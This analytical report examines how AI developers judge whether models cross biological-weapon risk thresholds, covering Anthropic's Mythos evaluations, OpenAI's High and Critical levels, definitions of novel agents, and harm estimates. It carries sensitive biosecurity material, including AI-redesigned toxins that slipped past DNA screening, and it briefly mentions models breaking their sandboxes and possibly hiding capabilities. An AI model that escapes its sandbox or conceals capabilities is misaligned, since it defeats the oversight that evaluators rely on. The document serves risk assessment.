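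The second weakness was poor strategic judgement. The model tended to accept a user's plan, sometimes after noticing a flaw in it, and it underestimated how much errors build up over a long project. This counts strongly against the model meeting the CB-2 threshold, as it did for Mythos Preview.

The lack of new ideas is weaker evidence. A team might make a known pathogen more dangerous by combining published results in a new way, and Anthropic probably counts enhanced pathogens as novel development. Reviewers could therefore have found few original ideas in the output of a model that still helps with this kind of novel weapon.

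Anthropic also argued that models usually do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best from them takes both scientific expertise and experience with AI. The need for both is a good reason to doubt that a novice would benefit much. It matters less for CB-2, because a team with millions of dollars can hire someone who is good at using AI. In the tabletop exercise, each biologist had a partner with that skill.

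Finally, Anthropic could not check whether the model's biological designs would work. It listed this limitation among its reasons against CB-2, but untested designs might turn out better or worse than reviewers think, so the lack of testing only makes the conclusion less certain.

### Safeguards after a near miss

Although Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, it added protections aimed at novel weapons. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that blocked requests for advanced biological research and passed them to a weaker model. Only vetted users could use the biological abilities of Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, sophisticated state would have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights.

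This is much of what Anthropic planned to do if a model crossed CB-2, so a formal crossing might have changed few of the safeguards. But it would have tied them to a stated threshold, whereas Anthropic added them at its own discretion and could loosen them the same way.

Anthropic soon loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. By early August it had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In early testing of Fable 5.2 in November, there were about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Anthropic said that the safeguards were as robust as before. Fewer false alarms help biologists, and fewer blocks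 need not mean weaker protection, but there is no published CB-2 requirement that outsiders can check the change against.

### Mythos 5.1

In between, Anthropic had treated two more models as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. It thought Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable in biology and chemistry than Mythos 5. It gave much the same reasons for its September conclusion, adding that the model made mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch.

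This time Anthropic published the scale its expert reviewers used. A score of 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, and 3 means it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A score of 4 is for insights that few experts could provide, which is close to the test for CB-2. The biologists' median score was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4.

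The chemistry scores depended heavily on the reviewer. Two of the three chemists considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as equal or worse. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary, argues that an assessor should still assume the newer model is more capable in dangerous areas. That assumption is safer, but if experts cannot detect a modest improvement, they might also miss the one that crosses the threshold.

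Anthropic repeated the tabletop exercise in September with a newer model, using two specialist and three generalist teams. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and one of the generalist teams received the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the model let generalists overcome most of the gap in expertise, while specialists remained modestly better at spotting technical problems. In June, the generalists had done better than the specialists. Such a reversal would be expected if the groups were about equal and the samples were small.

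Anthropic also added a more direct test of novelty, in which scientists on its fellowship programme tried to design a novel or enhanced agent. Mythos 5.1 contributed substantially to their designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the later steps. The fellows also needed their own expertise to get useful answers from the model. CB-2 requires a model to help people both design something new and carry the design out. On this evidence, Mythos 5.1 was better at helping with the design.

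The September decision depended heavily on the judgement of a few people. Anthropic reported no separate uplift trials like the two it had run in June, and reused the same two automated tests. METR tested the model's ability to automate AI research, but Anthropic described no comparable outside assessment of its conclusion about CB-2. Frontier Design Group helped to run one exercise, but that is not a review of the whole decision. An independent reviewer could check the whole decision by reading the unpublished results and questioning the staff who interpreted them, without repeating any dangerous work.

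### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic also decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, and Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. According to the results he quotes, 16 biologists worked on a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 other participants worked on one involving rare earths. Thirteen people in the first group and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

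Opus 5.5 did less well in this exercise. Graders estimated that the teams' work with it would have taken 8.4 working days without AI, compared with 15 for their work with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2, the stronger model, below CB-2, so it is very unlikely to have placed Opus 5.5 above that threshold. But the gap between the models is not large on every biological task. On a protein design test outside the CB-2 evaluation, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2.

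The estimates of working days can be compared within an exercise, but they cannot show a trend over the year because the teams' problems differed from one exercise to the next. The average was 72.5 days for Mythos 5 in June and 15 for Mythos 5.2 in November, but this drop is not evidence that the models became less useful.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, without specifying what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he is not convinced that it will catch a dangerous model in advance if each new model is only a little better than the last.

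### Does weak measurement favour "not crossed"?

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, uses the Mythos 5 decision to argue that the whole approach favours a finding of "not crossed". A developer cannot ethically test whether its model helps someone make and use a biological weapon, so it has to measure substitutes such as knowledge, planning and performance on separate tasks. The developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but one missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that it has not. According to the essay, this can happen without any bad faith.

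Part of this asymmetry is justified, because an actual attack would have to succeed at every stage. Suppose there are four independent stages, and an assessor is 80% confident that a model gets a team through each one. She should be only about 41% confident that it gets the team through all four, so she should conclude that the model probably has not crossed the threshold.

An evaluator introduces bias when she treats a stage that nobody tested as one the model failed. This criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5. Reviewers observed the weak ideas and poor judgement that Anthropic considered most disqualifying. But Anthropic also counted its own inability to validate the designs as a further limitation, and the criticism is fair on that point.

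Anthropic could also handle uncertainty differently without new tests. It treats a model as CB-1 unless there is compelling evidence that it is not, but it does not apply this rule to CB-2. Under that rule, Mythos 5 would very likely have counted as CB-2, since Anthropic described it as "near the border" and thought it might replace world-class experts in a few areas. The lean towards "not crossed" therefore depends on the burden of proof as well as the difficulty of measurement.

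The essay instead proposes that developers keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines but add warning levels between them, each tied to an obstacle on the way to a weapon and to something a developer can measure. It suggests measuring how long people take in uplift trials, or how much they have to correct the model, though its author does not claim the expertise to define the levels. Developers would commit in advance to which results would require stronger safeguards, leaving less room to explain away a worrying result. Evidence about one part of the process would then be a reason to add protection, even if other parts remained uncertain.

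The June decision would have been easier to follow if Anthropic had said beforehand that it would restrict advanced biology when generalists with a model matched specialists. The tabletop exercise would then have triggered the restriction, and Anthropic would have had to refer to that result when explaining any later loosening.

Anthropic's current tests are too noisy for such a rule, though. A trigger based on generalists outscoring specialists would have applied to Mythos 5 in June but not to Mythos 5.1 in September, even though Anthropic thought the newer model was slightly more capable. A trigger of 20 working days saved would have applied to Mythos 5 but not to Mythos 5.2. Warning levels would need larger groups of participants and the same task for every model. The participants would also have to be new each time, since people who had already solved the task would do better with any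 model.

### OpenAI and the biological Critical level

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic published its findings on Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but not for biology. At the end of October, nearly two months after Astra's release, OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights, only High for biology.

A High rating alone does not show whether OpenAI ruled out Critical or only lacked evidence for it. The difference matters because, in cybersecurity, OpenAI restricted its work on Astra once it could not rule out Critical. If it treated biology the same way, doubts like Anthropic's about Mythos 5 could be enough for OpenAI to act.

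Help to existing experts also matters more under OpenAI's wording, because a model can reach Critical by enabling an expert without replacing one. In the invented example above, the model raised the chances of success from 10% to 20% for a team that already had its specialist. This does not cross CB-2, but under OpenAI's wording the assessor would have to decide whether the increase amounts to enabling the team.

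## Telling a known agent from a novel one

An assessor needs to know what counts as a novel agent to decide whether a model helps people make one. OpenAI uses "known" and "novel" in its thresholds without defining them. Anthropic describes the stages of developing a novel agent and the harm it could do, but not how new the agent must be. Meta comes closest to a definition by requiring "significant new capabilities". Google DeepMind doesn't need a definition because its levels don't distinguish known agents from novel ones.

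The US government hasn't settled the matter either. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which governs what biological research federal money can pay for, mentions "novel forms of biological agents" but doesn't include "novel" among the fifteen terms it defines.

An agent could count as novel for at least five reasons: it is on no official list, nobody has made or found it before, its sequence or structure is unlike any known one, it does something no known agent does, or existing tests and treatments fail against it.

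### The official lists

Checking a list is the easiest of these tests, and two assessors with the same list will usually agree. But governments made the main lists for other purposes.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made its list to help health agencies prepare for bioterrorism. According to *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002), experts in infectious disease, public health, intelligence and law enforcement reviewed earlier lists of biological threats in June 1999 and picked the agents they thought most dangerous to civilians. CDC staff then scored these agents and sorted them into three categories. Category A, the highest priority, contains smallpox, anthrax, plague, botulism, tularemia, and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. The ranking reflects how much damage an attack would do and what it would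 take to prepare for one, not how likely anyone is to use the agent.

US law lists the select agents, and a laboratory needs the government's approval to hold or transfer any of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the select agent programme is the only federal programme for biological safety and security with enforceable legal penalties, and it covers only certain agents and toxins.

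The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list chemicals that member states must declare and open to inspection. Costanzi Research notes that the rules for Schedule 1 are particularly strict. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so an unlisted chemical is not necessarily new or legal to use.

An assessor can therefore use a list to confirm that an agent is known, but an agent's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it is novel. Governments may have left it out because it was too obscure or not dangerous enough, or because they had not finished negotiating. They have also begun to rely less on lists. The U.S. Government describes its July 2026 research policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one.

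OpenAI's unaided route to Critical covers only a "regulated or novel" biological threat. An agent that scientists know well but no government regulates is neither, so on a literal reading a model could produce it unaided without reaching Critical.

### What "a novel CDC Class A biological agent" can mean

OpenAI's one example of a highly dangerous novel threat vector is something "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent". The CDC calls its groups categories, not classes, and Category A contains only agents that the experts already knew about. Rotz and colleagues explain that the experts considered genetically engineered agents in 1999 but left them out because nobody could predict what they would be like or plan a specific medical response.

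The phrase can therefore only mean a new agent that is about as severe as those in Category A. But the CDC and OpenAI describe severity somewhat differently. OpenAI summarises it as high mortality and ease of transmission. The criteria in the CDC's *Bioterrorism Agents/Diseases* are easy spread from person to person *or* easy dissemination, along with mortality, public panic and the need for special preparations. Rotz and colleagues scored anthrax, botulism and tularemia at zero for spread between people. If that is what OpenAI means by transmission, these three agents, half of the entries in Category A, do not fit its summary.

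An assessor could face this problem with a new toxin as deadly as botulinum toxin. It would be comparable to a Category A agent by the CDC's criteria but not by OpenAI's summary. The summary probably matters more here, because OpenAI also expects a comparable agent to be capable of killing millions, and a toxin, which does not spread from person to person, would have to reach each victim directly.

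Some of the CDC's criteria also measure a country's defences. Smallpox scored high for special preparation partly because the United States needed more vaccine, and Rotz and colleagues expected its score to fall once there was enough. A new agent would almost always score high on this criterion, because nobody would have a vaccine or a laboratory test for it. An assessor who applied the CDC's scheme literally would count novelty twice, first in deciding that the agent is new and again in deciding how severe it is.

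The CDC placed future threats in Category C, its lowest priority. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Biological Threats* describes that category as emerging pathogens that people could engineer for mass dissemination in the future. In 1999, the CDC did not think these agents posed a high risk, and it planned to deal with them through general measures such as better detection of unexplained illness.

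### Judging the agent itself

Most people would call an agent novel if nobody had made or found it before. That standard is very easy to meet, since influenza viruses change constantly and a toxin with one trivial alteration is strictly speaking a new molecule. Applying it also requires knowing what other people have done in secret. Some of the experts at the 1999 meeting had security clearances and reviewed classified intelligence about suspected threats, which an AI company's assessors may not be able to do.

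Measuring how closely an agent resembles known ones keeps trivially altered agents from counting as novel, because resemblance comes in degrees. However, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and the result depends on what the assessor compares. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of scientists advising the US government, notes that AI tools can redesign a protein so that it keeps its structure but shares little of its sequence with the original. Such a protein would count as novel in a comparison of sequences but not of structures.

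One could instead ask whether the agent does anything that known agents do not, which is roughly Meta's approach. This test ignores differences that would not matter to a victim, but a wholly new virus exactly as deadly and contagious as smallpox would count as known.

Rules for companies that make synthetic DNA have been moving from resemblance towards function. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, revised its guidance so that a "sequence of concern" is any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, even if it comes from an unregulated agent. A binding version has proved difficult to write. One federal standard was due to switch from resemblance to function on 13 October 2026, but less than two weeks earlier Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance companies needed to apply it.

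On 5 November the White House issued a new DNA screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain a list and an algorithm for deciding which sequences are of concern. AI developers could eventually adopt this approach, which would at least give different companies the same answer. But the algorithm will be designed to identify dangerous sequences, which can come from long-known agents, so flagging a sequence would not show that its agent is novel.

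Under the last test, an agent is novel if existing detection, vaccines and treatments would fail against it. This fits OpenAI's reason for worrying about new agents, which is that there would be "few available societal safeguards" against them. But the test can give odd results. A familiar virus with no good treatment would count as novel until somebody developed one, while a new agent that responded to ordinary antibiotics would not.

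The U.S. Government's July research policy contains versions of the last two tests, though it does not use them to define novelty. It restricts research that could make an agent more harmful or more transmissible, weaken the effect of vaccines and treatments, or help the agent escape detection, if the result could seriously harm society. Most of these changes could produce something new. But the policy also restricts re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent, which may be dangerous because people may have lost their immunity to it.

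### Four borderline cases

Four public cases show how much the tests' results differ. The table has separate entries for the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents, before and after governments added them to the chemical weapons schedules.

| | On no official list? | New identity? | Unlike known sequences or structures? | New function? | Defeats existing defences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus** | No, a US select agent since 2005 | No | No | No | Probably not |
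| **Novichoks before listing** | Yes | No, though few people knew of them | Yes, compared with the scheduled families | No | Partly |
| **Novichoks after listing** | No | No | No, since the schedule includes their families | No | Partly |
| **AI-redesigned proteins, 2025** | Unclear, because the original may be listed | Yes | Sequence yes, structure no | Not by design, but untested | Some screening software at first, with medical defences untested |
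| **AI-designed phage genomes, 2025** | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No threat to people |

#### The 1918 influenza virus

In 2005, scientists reconstructed the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and the US government made it a select agent. It counts as known under every test in the table. Even so, the reconstruction brought back a virus that had killed tens of millions of people and that nobody could have obtained from nature. The US government's clause on extinct agents arguably covers such work, although the policy does not name the 1918 virus.

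The case also shows that an agent's classification can depend on which list the assessor uses. Influenza is not in the CDC's Category A as published in 2002, so an assessor who used that list to recognise known agents would have to classify one of the most notorious viruses in history as novel. Under OpenAI's framework, "known" is the better classification because the virus has a precedent. Helping a novice make it would then count towards the High threshold, but helping an expert make it would not count towards Critical.

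#### The Novichoks

The Soviet Union developed the Novichoks during the Cold War (Arms Control Association, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*). They became widely known in March 2018, when someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, confirmed that the poison was a Novichok. On 27 November 2019, member states agreed to add the group to Schedule 1, and the change was due to take effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW 2020).

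An assessor relying on the schedules would therefore have called these agents novel for more than two years after the OPCW had identified one in an attack. The timing depended on diplomacy, since Russia opposed the addition until other states accepted its proposal to list further chemicals. The agents themselves did not change in 2019 or 2020. The additions to the schedules were the first since the convention came into force in 1997.

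Using a list can also misclassify a novel agent as known. Chemistry World reports that states added five families of compounds to the list, and a family can include chemicals that nobody has ever made. A chemical made for the first time could therefore be new by identity but already listed.

The Novichoks are nerve agents that work in broadly the same way as sarin, so their function was not new. It is harder to decide whether they defeated existing defences. According to ChemistryViews, the British government called the Salisbury poison extremely rare, and both Skripals barely survived. Since they survived and laboratories identified the substance, the defences did not fail completely.

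#### Redesigned proteins

In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and their partners published a study of the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. They used AI to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins, and some programs failed to recognise some of the new versions. Several programs recognised most of the new versions after their developers updated them. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the study could not show which would have worked.

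The tests differ most on the redesigned proteins, which are new molecules with new sequences but were meant to preserve the structure and function of the originals. An assessor who goes by identity would count them as novel agents, while one who goes by function would count them as known toxins in a new form. The second reading fits OpenAI's thresholds better, because OpenAI describes the risk behind High with reference to "known reference-class threats", which suggests that a new member of a familiar class is still known.

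The result also shows that one defence can fail while others still work. A protein that screening software does not recognise may still cause a familiar illness that doctors know how to treat. Some of the software also failed to recognise the protein only until the developers updated it, so an assessor could have judged the same protein novel before the update and known after it.

#### Phage genomes

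Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria but not people, animals or plants. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in 2025 that they had used AI to design complete phage genomes, and published the work in *Science* in August 2026. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), they built 285 of the designs, and 16 produced phages that reproduced and killed bacteria.

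All 16 viruses are new by identity, but they are recognisably related to a natural phage. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* describes them as potentially new species. Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature* reports only that one of them might qualify as a new species under certain taxonomic thresholds. Whether that phage counts as a new species therefore depends on where taxonomists draw the line between species, as well as on the phage itself.

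Their function is mostly familiar too, since they kill the same kind of bacteria as the natural phage. However, some outcompeted the natural phage in direct competition, and a mixture of them worked against strains that had become resistant to it. An assessor could call this a new function or an improvement on an old one, depending on how broadly they describe the function.

The phages are the clearest case of novelty without danger. Like most organisms, they are absent from lists of dangerous agents because they don't threaten anyone. They still count as "biological agents" under the July policy's very broad definition, which includes microorganisms that harm any "other living organism", because phages harm bacteria. OpenAI's phrase "highly dangerous" and Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 would exclude them.

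### What AI tools can and cannot design

The phages also matter because they came after the most thorough official assessment of what AI can design, a March 2025 National Academies study that covered specialised biological tools but not general chatbots. The committee considered three tasks in order of difficulty.

It found that available tools could already design simple biomolecules and redesign toxins. Harm from these would probably be local, because a toxin does not reproduce or spread between victims. This is the strongest evidence in the report that AI can help with something new, but it concerns the kind of novelty that worries OpenAI and Anthropic least.

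On making an existing pathogen more harmful, the committee thought that tools might predict some specific features related to virulence. But the tools lacked good data, and a pathogen's behavior depends on complicated interactions with its host that are hard to model.

The hardest task was designing a virus from scratch. The committee concluded that no available tool could do it, and knew of no biological datasets that could train such a tool. It thought the ability to design a new virus would raise the risk most if it appeared, partly because defenders would know little about the virus and would respond more slowly.

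The phage work has made that last finding partly out of date. A model has now designed complete genomes for viruses that reproduce, which the committee thought was far beyond the tools of the time. But the National Academies describe de novo design as working without an existing example, and the 16 phages have a close natural relative. The work also provides little evidence about the committee's main concern, a virus that spreads among people. The researchers excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from the training data, and a phage's success in a dish of bacteria is much easier to measure than transmission in a human population.

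One of the committee's recommendations was that the government should assess the risk of bioweapons if AI models could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". The phage models failed about 17 times for every success, so it is debatable whether they do this predictably. An assessment would still be sensible, since it costs little and the committee wanted to act on early signs. Xinhua reports that Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University raised biosecurity concerns in a commentary published alongside the study and called for a legal requirement to screen orders for synthetic genetic material.

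The Congressional Research Service returned to the subject on 16 November 2026. It drew general conclusions and did not repeat the committee's technical assessment. It said that scientists still have to make and test an AI design to learn whether it works, and that many designs may not be viable. It also cited a NIST warning that current screening tools might not detect new sequences of concern.

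Both documents treat physical production as a separate obstacle. The National Academies found that biological design tools do not necessarily make production easier, although better automated laboratories might. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its CB-2 evaluations, where plans for novel agents failed in the later steps. U.S. Government research policy also separates design from production. It restricts dangerous computer-designed agents once researchers plan to create them, but generally does not restrict purely computational design. OpenAI could make a similar distinction to clarify whether an expert who has only a design has "developed" a threat.

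### Novel to whom?

An agent can be new to the world, to the person making it, or to the people defending against it. The frameworks rarely specify which sense applies.

OpenAI's "novel" cannot mean new to the person. Almost any agent is new to a novice, so almost every novice's project would count as novel, and the word "known" in the High threshold would cover almost nothing. The skill axis also already covers the person's experience.

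Its wording supports both of the other readings. The phrase "no ready precedent" suggests that the threat must be new to the world, while the reference to few available safeguards concerns defenders. The two conditions usually coincide, but not always. In 2018 the Novichoks were decades old but still unfamiliar to most of the doctors who might have had to treat a victim. A new bacterium that responded to common antibiotics would not be much of a problem for defenders.

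A disease can also become novel to defenders again. Rotz and colleagues warned that eliminating a disease may add it to the list of threats, because populations lose the immunity they got from infection or vaccination. Smallpox is an example. Without immunity to it, the world would face some of the same problems as with a new virus, but doctors know what smallpox is and how to vaccinate against it, so novelty to defenders cannot be the whole definition.

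The most workable reading of OpenAI's Critical threshold requires both that the agent be new to the world, meaning more than a minor variant of something known, and that defenders have no adequate response ready. On this reading, the 1918 virus and the Novichoks are known, and the redesigned proteins probably are too. The phages may be new to the world, but nobody needs a defence against them.

An assessor can use a computer to check a design against a list, or to compare its sequence and structure with known ones. These checks can establish that the design is unfamiliar, but she has to rely on predictions and expert opinion to judge whether it would be a new kind of threat. Someone would have to make the agent to find out what it does or whether a vaccine stops it, and no developer should do that to rate a model.

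## Combinations without a threshold, and whether the ranking holds

Even if an assessor could always tell a known agent from a novel one, OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, would still omit some cases. Some of these omissions are harmless because any model that fits the case must also reach one of those levels. The table shows which ones, assuming the assessor knows only what the left-hand column describes.

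| What the model enables | Must it be High? | Must it be Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known agent | Yes | No |
| A novice makes a highly dangerous novel agent | Almost always | Almost always |
| A novice makes a less dangerous novel agent | Almost always | No |
| A trained graduate makes a known agent | Unclear | No |
| An expert makes a known agent | No | No |
| An expert makes a less dangerous novel agent | No | No |
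| An expert makes a highly dangerous novel agent | No | Yes |

### Novices with novel agents

A model that enables a novice to make a highly dangerous new agent should also enable an expert to do so, since the expert can follow the same advice and is better at noticing mistakes. The model would therefore meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, so OpenAI does not need a separate threshold for novices.

This argument assumes that the expert needed the model. There may be new agents that experts could already make but never have, such as variants of known toxins. A model that enabled a novice to make one of these would not be Critical, because experts could have made it without the model. It would very probably still be High, because a model that can guide a novice through making a new agent can presumably guide a novice through making a known one.

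The argument also depends on expertise never being a hindrance, and Anthropic's small June exercise with Mythos 5 is only weak evidence that it can be.

Without this threshold, OpenAI does not distinguish between a model that enables a few hundred specialists to make a new pathogen and one that enables every biology student to do so. Both would be Critical. This matters little for now. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reports that many of the experts he interviewed thought an individual was unlikely to discover a new virus capable of causing a pandemic, especially without training.

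### Why neither level implies the other

A model can be High without being Critical, because it can teach existing methods without being able to invent new ones. It can also be Critical without being High. For example, a specialised design tool might list candidate designs without explaining them. An expert could pick out and develop the promising ones, but a novice would not know what to do with them.

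The two kinds of model need different safeguards. Refusals and monitoring suit a model that answers questions in plain language. They would do less for the design tool, because a harmful request might look much like a harmless one. Its developer would therefore have to rely more on vetting users. If a developer reports only the highest level a model has reached, outsiders cannot tell whether a Critical model also helps novices.

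### Experts with known agents

A model that helps experts with known agents can fall short of both High and Critical, because High requires that novices be able to act on its advice and Critical requires a new agent. OpenAI described o1-preview in roughly these terms in 2024.

In its High threshold, OpenAI requires a novice to have a "basic relevant technical background", which plausibly describes how little training must be enough for the model's help to work. A literal reading would close the gap by also covering a professor of virology, who has that background, but it is less plausible because the word "novice" would then add nothing.

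The "net new" test offers a better reason for leaving experts out. If experts can already make known agents, a model that helps them doesn't make anything newly possible. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, which involved no AI, fit this argument. They killed five people and infected 17 others, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), and investigators concluded that the sender had sophisticated laboratory equipment and the skills to use it.

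But many experts cannot make the agents that matter most. Righetti's model covers attacks in which one person, or a group of up to five, makes a known virus in the hope of starting an epidemic. Righetti estimates that only about 20% of the roughly 150,000 people worldwide with doctorates in laboratory biology could synthesise such a virus. An AI model might enable the other 80% to do so.

He also estimates that, among people with the ability, those with these doctorates are ten times as likely to try as people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), because the doctorate holders are more aware that the option exists and have more reason to expect success. He puts the yearly chance of an attack without help from AI at 0.35% from people with the doctorates, 0.1% from the STEM graduates and 0.05% from everyone else. These figures are very uncertain,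 and the range for the doctorate holders runs from 0.02% to 6%. On his central estimates, experts with known agents are the largest source of this risk without AI.

Righetti then considers an AI system that coaches people through both laboratory work and planning. It doubles the share of people with doctorates who could make the virus, raises the share of STEM graduates who could from 1% to 11%, and makes those graduates twice as likely to try. Scaling his earlier figures in proportion gives a yearly chance of about 0.7% for people with doctorates and 2.2% for the graduates.

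This supports OpenAI's decision to prioritize novices, because they account for most of the increase in risk. But the experts' increase of 0.35 percentage points is more than three times the graduates' entire risk before AI. A model that helped only experts would cause that increase without meeting the High threshold.

### People and agents in between

Some people are neither novices nor experts, such as the graduate students whom specialists expected ChatGPT agent to help most. Anterola and colleagues sensibly use a person at master's level to test the upper end of High, but OpenAI does not say how much training still counts as "basic". Two assessors could therefore reasonably give different ratings to a model that helps only people who have spent a year in a laboratory.

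Small teams raise a different problem, because OpenAI's Critical level refers to a single expert. A model might help a team mainly by covering the one subject none of its members knows.

Anthropic mentions groups, but some groups fall between its thresholds. For example, three biologists with doctorates and $200,000 are too skilled for the lower threshold and probably have too little money for the upper one. Once a model reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends industry safeguards that cover "relatively small teams". These safeguards would apply to the three biologists, but a model would not reach that threshold just by helping them.

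Novel agents also vary in how dangerous they are. Killing 50,000 people is severe harm by OpenAI's definition, but an agent that could do so might not be dangerous enough for the Critical threshold, which OpenAI justifies by the possibility of millions of deaths. OpenAI says its wider safety work also deals with harms below the severe level, but 50,000 deaths is well above that level.

### A worked example

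The report's earlier formula for expected harm can show whether Critical really involves more danger than High. Here it is in terms of what the model adds:

added deaths a year = attempts a year × rise in success rate × deaths per success

All the figures in the table are invented. An attempt rate of 0.01 means one attempt in a hundred years.

| Case | Attempts a year | Rise in success rate | Deaths per success | Added deaths a year |
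|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, known agent (High) | 1 | 4.9 points | 1,000 | 49 |
| Experts, novel agent (Critical) | 0.01 | 4.9 points | 10,000,000 | 4,900 |
| Experts, deadlier known agent (no level) | 0.01 | 30 points | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Novices, the same deadlier known agent (High) | 1 | 4.9 points | 1,000,000 | 49,000 |

OpenAI's ranking holds in the top two rows. Experts try one hundredth as often as novices, but an attack with their agent kills ten thousand times as many people, so the Critical case adds a hundred times as many deaths as the High case.

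No level covers the experts with a deadlier known agent, yet they add about 60 times as many deaths as the novices in the top row. This reversal comes mainly from the agent, which kills a thousand times as many people. Their larger rise in success contributes another factor of about six. If the agent killed only 1,000 people, the experts would add 3 deaths a year, and leaving them out would look reasonable.

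Experts could easily gain 30 points when novices gain only 4.9, because the same advice adds far more percentage points for someone who can carry it out. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the chances of completing each stage. Suppose that a model raises everyone's chance of making a sound plan from 40% to 90% but doesn't improve their laboratory work. An expert with a 60% chance of completing the laboratory work would see her overall chance rise from 24% to 54%. A novice with a 5% chance in the laboratory would go from 2% to 4.5%.

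The bottom row reverses the order of High and Critical. Novices with the deadlier known agent add ten times as many deaths as experts with the novel one. What drives this is the number of attempts, because a hundred times as many attempts outweigh a tenfold difference in deaths. With the other figures unchanged, the two cases would be equal if the known agent killed 100,000 people. More generally, the Critical case is worse only if

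deaths from novel agent ÷ deaths from known agent > (novice attempts × novice rise) ÷ (expert attempts × expert rise)

The bottom row also assumes that novices gain as much from a model with the deadlier agent as with the weaker one. If the deadlier agent is much harder to make, and a model raises novices' chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, novices add 1,000 deaths a year and the original order returns.

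Righetti's estimates suggest that the bottom two rows, with a million deaths, are more realistic than the top one, with a thousand. He gives a known virus a 20% chance of causing an epidemic after release, and expects such an epidemic to kill about 2.5 million people, which is an average of 500,000 deaths per release.

His figures also imply a smaller gap in attempts. If people tried at the rates he gives whether or not they had the ability, STEM graduates would make about 0.6 attempts a year and people with laboratory doctorates about 0.045. The ratio would be about 13 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, which makes the experts' cases more important relative to the novices'.

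The Critical case is the hardest to check, because experts disagree about how hard it would be to invent a new pathogen and nobody can run the trial that would settle it. The order of High and Critical depends on the estimate that a model raises experts' chance of making the novel agent by 4.9 percentage points, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If the increase were 0.049 points, the Critical case would add only 49 deaths a year, the same as the top row.

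### The case for keeping two levels

OpenAI could accept this arithmetic and still defend its framework. Its levels mark a few points at which it must act, and it never presented them as a complete classification of dangers. A general model that gives experts a lot of help with known agents soon helps novices too. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium in September 2024 and treated ChatGPT agent as High ten months later. Once OpenAI treats a model as High, the safeguards apply to all its users, including the experts whom the threshold does not mention.

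OpenAI had no level for help to experts, but GPT-Rosalind-6, a model built for professional scientists, still reached High. Infobae reports that it exceeded OpenAI's indicative lines for High on three of four tests, after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers in case safety training was hiding what the model knew. This adjustment raised its score on a test of knowledge about biological risk from 78.3% to 85.0%, against a line of 80%.

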